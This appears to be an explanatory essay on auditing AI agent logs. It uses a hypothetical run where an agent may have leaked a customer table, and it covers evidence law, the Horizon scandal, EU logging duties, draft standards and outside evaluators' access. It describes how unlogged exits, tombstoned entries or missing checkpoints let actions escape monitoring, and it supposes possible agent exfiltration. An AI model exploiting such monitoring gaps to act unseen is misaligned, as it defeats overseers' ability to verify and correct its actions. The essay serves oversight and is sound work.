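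| A custodian or other qualified person explains the record | Someone who understands the recorder testifies or signs a certificate | That person may not know what the recorder misses |
| The opponent does not show that the record is untrustworthy | The log has no signs of tampering, outages or false entries | The opponent may have no access to the recorder |

Recording "regularly" is a lower standard than recording "completely", so a proxy log that misses one leak in ten might still pass. If that log shows no leak, someone who started at even odds should put the chance of a leak at about 9%. That is easily low enough for the operator to win a civil case, where a party usually has to show only that its version is more likely than not. A court can therefore accept a denial even if an auditor would call it undecidable.

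North Carolina's version of the rule, quoted in the UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records*, applies only if the business regularly made and preserved such records. An operator that deletes its logs after 30 days would find that harder to show. For public records, vLex's *§ 33.13 Absence of Public Records* notes that a party must also show a diligent search. In *United States v. Diaz-Lopez* (2010), an agent had searched an immigration database by name, identification number and date of birth, and the court rejected the objection that his testimony lacked a foundation. An auditor should document searches of an agent's log just as carefully, because a search for files.example would miss an entry that contains only the site's IP address.

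A court may admit an operator's log but exclude the operator's own report on the incident. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as an ordinary business record because the railway had prepared it mainly for litigation. A report stating that the operator "found no sign of a leak" could meet the same objection.

It is uncertain how judges will apply all this to AI agents. The UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* reports almost no criminal appeal cases in North Carolina about either rule. Some courts also hold that the hearsay rule does not apply to records that a machine generates without human input. The parties would then argue about whether the recorder works properly instead of about Rule 803(7).

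### Certified logs and logs that an AI system reads

Since 2017, a party has been able to authenticate electronic records without calling a witness. A qualified person can instead certify that a system produces accurate results, under Rule 902(13), or that a copy matches the original, under Rule 902(14), usually by comparing hashes. An operator could use both rules for a proxy log, but neither certificate would show that every connection went through the proxy.

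*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) similarly explains that certification under Rule 902(13) establishes authenticity but doesn't guarantee reliability. The committee had proposed a new Rule 707 to test the reliability of some machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert. The rule would apply only to output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. It probably wouldn't cover an ordinary list of connections, but it might cover a language model's conclusion that 2,000 tool calls contain no sign of a leak.

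The revised draft would ordinarily require a party to have an expert explain how the AI system reached its result. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. These would also be good questions to ask the investigators who used GPT-5.6 Sol to read OpenAI's transcripts.

Rule 707 is a long way from becoming law. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that public comment ended in February 2026 and that the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for more study in June. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October to discuss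 whether the rule was needed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

For now, the opponent has to show that a log is untrustworthy under Rule 803(7). A customer suing the operator of the disputed run might have to do this without access to the proxy, its settings or its error reports.

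### The Post Office Horizon cases

The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm this can do. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. The Post Office used records from Fujitsu's Horizon computer system to prosecute hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) attributes hundreds of wrongful convictions to faults in Horizon.

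Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until Parliament repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the party relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had worked properly. After the repeal, a subpostmaster who suspected a fault had to find evidence of it, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

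In December 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that Horizon had bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu could change branch records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had repeatedly denied that this remote access was possible, so its prosecutions had relied on the false claim that nobody outside the branch could have altered the accounts.

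A hash chain whose keys Fujitsu controlled would not have exposed these changes. If each branch had received a signed checkpoint at the end of each day, a subpostmaster could have shown that someone had altered the accounts later. If a bug had created the shortfall when Horizon first wrote the entry, the checkpoint would not have helped, and the subpostmaster would have needed a separate record, such as the bank's own list of transactions.

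In a 2025 consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the UK government asked for views on the presumption. The consultation has closed, but as of September 2026 its page showed no outcome, and the presumption appears to remain in force. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform after the Horizon inquiry published the first volume of its final report. It also cited a fault in the courts' own computer system that had made evidence disappear or appear lost. An academic submission by Probable Futures described both section 69 and the presumption that replaced it as outdated.

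Before courts rely on a missing entry, they should at least make the operator answer questions about bugs in its recorder and remote access to it. If the Post Office had been required to show that Horizon was reliable, it would have had to ask Fujitsu those questions before it could prosecute. Such a requirement would not stop a party determined to mislead the court. DIGIT reported that the government attributes the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which it says a different presumption would not have prevented.

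### If the operator has lost the log

US Civil Rule 37(e) applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic information it should have preserved for a lawsuit, and the information is lost as a result. If the information can't be replaced and its loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can presume the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

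This fits the earlier calculation, in which the accidental loss of a log was no evidence of a leak.

A party's duty to preserve records normally begins when it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. For the disputed run, that was probably when the customer table appeared for sale. The operator would be unlikely to face a penalty if a routine 30-day schedule had deleted the proxy log a week before that. But if the operator let the schedule keep deleting logs after it learned of the sale, a court might well order a remedy.

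An operator that never logged network connections has no such log to lose, so the rule doesn't apply to it. The rule therefore does little to stop operators from protecting themselves by recording less. Preventing that requires an obligation to create the record.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Article 21 lets a regulator request logs from the provider.

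These duties were to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. Zhao and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 12 does not require a hash chain, an outside checkpoint, a second writer or a record of every connection. An operator could comply with a log that doesn't record the kind of action it later needs to deny. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, given that Microsoft needed logs from 26 months earlier to explain how its signing key was stolen.

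The disputed run may not be covered, because a coding agent isn't high-risk just because it can access a customer table. If the table contains personal data about people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation will usually apply instead. It requires an organisation to be able to show that it protected this data, so a regulator need not accept an unsupported denial. But it doesn't prescribe a log format for AI agents.

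### Technical standards

Standards could fill in the details, and several are in progress. This table gives their status in September 2026:

| Document | Status | Tamper evidence | Completeness | Independent writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging | Final draft | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| prEN 18229-1, a European standard that covers logging | Under approval | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
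| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | IETF working-group draft | Required | Minimum fields, but no way to reveal an unrecorded action | No general requirement |
| Agent Audit Trail | One person's draft, submitted to the IETF | Hash chain required, signatures optional | Entries required before some actions | Recommended at higher trust levels |

Zhao and colleagues could not obtain the text of the ISO or European standard, so could not check what either requires. They stress that even a mandatory requirement in an IETF draft creates no legal duty. They recommend that standards name a second writer for each type of important action, and that operators routinely compare the two records, so that more denials can be audited.

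*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) comes closest to this. The draft has five trust levels, from L0 for an agent with no cryptographic identity to L4 for one whose identity other systems continuously check. At L0 and L1, an agent may write its own log. From L2 up, the draft only recommends that a separate component write the log, so an operator can claim to follow the draft without one.

The draft also requires a record before certain actions. In a high-risk system, for example, the recorder must write an entry before the agent sends a message or changes a database. A second entry then gives the result. A hash chain alone can't prove that the first entry came before the action, but an outside timestamp can, if the recorder obtains it before releasing the action. The draft makes these timestamps optional but recommends them from L3.

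Two of the draft's privacy measures make it harder to prove that an agent did not do something. A tool-call entry contains only a hash of the arguments, so an auditor might see that the agent used a web tool but not which site it contacted.

The other measure lets an operator erase an entry's content in response to a data-protection request. It replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the entry's time, original action type and hash, so the rest of the chain still verifies. If a tombstone replaces the entry for one of the 312 connection attempts in the disputed run, the auditor can tell that an attempt took place but not where it went. The log then no longer supports the claim about destinations unless another record shows where that attempt went.

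The draft recommends keeping high-risk systems' records for 12 months and others for six. Its legal guidance needs updating because it still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU duties. There is broad agreement on the general aim. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors, includes auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

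### What access do outside investigators have?

AI companies have begun to give outside investigators regular access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees' and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

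In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These terms are a clear improvement on a six-day visit after an incident. Someone who already works inside a company can learn which systems keep logs and ask for the logs before they expire. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these assessors depend on agreements with the companies they assess.

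Employee-like access may let METR's staff read raw logs at Anthropic, at least those that employees can read. OpenAI's assessors may also be able to read raw logs if the logs are within their scope. To detect whether logs were later rewritten, assessors at either company would also need checkpoints made when the logs were recorded. The main published terms cover access, scope and publication, but don't make clear whether assessors can hold checkpoints or take copies of raw logs away.

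Adding checkpoints to these agreements would be easy. A 32-byte fingerprint of a large log reveals practically nothing about its entries, so confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold it. Raw logs are more sensitive, but the company could leave encrypted copies with a third party and release the key only if a dispute arose.

Redactions need more care in a report that clears a company than in one that criticises it. If an assessor reports 20 violations and the company removes the details of one, readers still know about the other 19. But when the assessor reports that no agent contacted a forbidden site, a single withheld entry could show that one did. The assessor should therefore state how many relevant entries or systems were unavailable and whether the redactions affect the verdict.

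### An audit of the disputed run

Suppose the operator of the disputed run agrees to an audit. The operator had rented the sandbox's machine from a cloud company, which kept its own list of network connections, and had sent hourly checkpoints of its proxy log to an outside timestamping service.

The auditor first agrees with the operator on exactly what to check. Zhao and colleagues provide a worksheet for this, which might look as follows:

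| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as announced | "No exfiltration occurred" |
| Policy | Version 6 of the network rules, which permits only the package mirror and the search service |
| Actions and period | Every connection that left the sandbox, from its creation to its deletion |
| Records and writers | Proxy log (operator), connection list (cloud company), request logs (the mirror and the search service) |
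| Decision rule | One genuine connection elsewhere contradicts the claim. It is supported only if the records cover every exit and all connections comply. Otherwise it is undecidable |
| Out of reach | Whether the permitted requests contained hidden data, and what the agent intended |

The auditor adds the result and any gaps at the end. The final report has to make clear that the worksheet tests a narrower claim than the one the operator announced.

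Next, the operator suspends automatic deletion and gives the auditor copies of the proxy log, the harness's log, the network rules and the sandbox's settings. The auditor immediately asks the cloud company, the mirror, the search service and the model provider to preserve their records, since any of them might delete old logs within weeks. Both sides record the SHA-256 hash of every file, which will make the copies easier to certify under Rule 902(14).

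The auditor then gets the hourly checkpoints from the timestamping service, not from the operator, and compares them with the proxy log. There should be one for each of the 40 hours and a final one covering the closing entry. If the final checkpoint is missing, the operator could have changed the last hour's entries, about 16 of the 624. The auditor also checks that the operator named this as its official log before the run, in case the operator kept a second version.

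The auditor then compares the records in both directions. The proxy log shows 240 requests to the mirror and 60 to the search service, and the outside companies' logs should match. Every connection on the cloud company's list should also appear in the proxy log. For claims about tool calls, the auditor would compare the harness's log with the model provider's full list of requests from the operator's accounts.

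Suppose the mirror's log has 241 requests from the sandbox. The extra request went to a permitted destination, so it doesn't contradict the claim. But it shows that something reached the internet without leaving an entry in the proxy log, and whatever made that request could also have contacted a file-sharing site. Unless the cloud company's list covers every connection made by that route, the claim becomes undecidable.

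If all the records match, the auditor still has to check for actions that none of them captured, by confirming that the list of exits is complete, that all 14,400 heartbeats are present and that the recorder's count of lost events is zero. The auditor can also rebuild the sandbox and send test transfers through each exit, but this only shows how the rebuilt version behaves.

The verdict should be specific enough that nobody can mistake it for a general clearance. If every check succeeded, the auditor might write:

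- Supported: the sandbox connected only to the package mirror and the search service.
- Undecidable: whether any customer data left the sandbox. The text of the permitted requests could have carried at most 600 kB, which is too little for the full table but enough for several thousand rows.
- Missing: the operator kept no record of which programs opened the table.

The operator could no longer reasonably announce that "no exfiltration occurred". It could say that its agent did not send the complete table in the text of its requests, which might be what most customers want to know. A court could go further and find that the agent probably wasn't responsible, for example if the seller's copy contained customers who joined after the run.

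### Matching the log to the person who must trust it

This audit would not satisfy everyone, because a customer who suspects the company of a cover-up needs much more evidence than a manager who trusts its security team. If an AI company runs its own agents, as OpenAI did in the July incident, it is both the operator and the model provider, so the provider's copies are no longer independent.

| Whom the auditor distrusts | Log design | Who writes the main record | Who holds the log or checkpoints |
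|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | A proxy and tool gateway outside the sandbox, with entries sent immediately to another machine | The operator's security team | The security team, on a system the agent can't reach |
| The operator | An attested proxy as the only exit, with a witnessed log and outside timestamps | Software that the operator can't change unnoticed, on another company's hardware | Witnesses hold checkpoints, and an outside custodian holds an encrypted copy of the log |
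| The operator and model provider together | The same design, with a separate connection record and logs from the receiving systems | A cloud or network company independent of both, and the owners of the receiving systems | Witnesses and a custodian that neither company chose alone |

In each case, the operator has to block every other route by which the agent could act without being logged. Even the strongest design won't satisfy an auditor who also distrusts the hardware manufacturer or suspects that the cloud company is helping the operator. The auditor therefore has to state whom they trust, and the operator has to identify the records that support its claim.

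### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Operators may object that this is too expensive. For the claim about destinations, staff time supports that objection better than storage does. The disputed run's proxy log takes up less than 1 MB and outside timestamps cost little, but someone has to maintain the list of exits, investigate missing heartbeats and answer the auditor's questions. Demanding witnesses and attested hardware would be excessive for an agent that only edits public documents, but reasonable for one that can read a large customer database.

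CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, takes a similar view in its response *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025). It expects that if the UK presumption were removed, lawyers would soon settle on what evidence shows that a computer record is sound, and the burden would shrink as they got used to it. The same could happen with agent logs, particularly if standards specified a few levels of evidence for different risks.

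Privacy is a stronger objection, because the fullest logs may contain passwords, employees' searches or the customer data that the operator is trying to protect. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping destinations and byte counts for years but deleting the text of requests sooner, although nobody can then check old requests for customer data. The operator should decide how long to keep the text before an incident occurs, based on the claims it expects to make.

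Companies also have legitimate secrets in their logs, such as unreleased products or security weaknesses. Courts already handle this by letting only lawyers and independent experts see sensitive documents. An operator that refuses even this can keep its log private, but the auditor should then return a verdict of "undecidable" and report the refusal.
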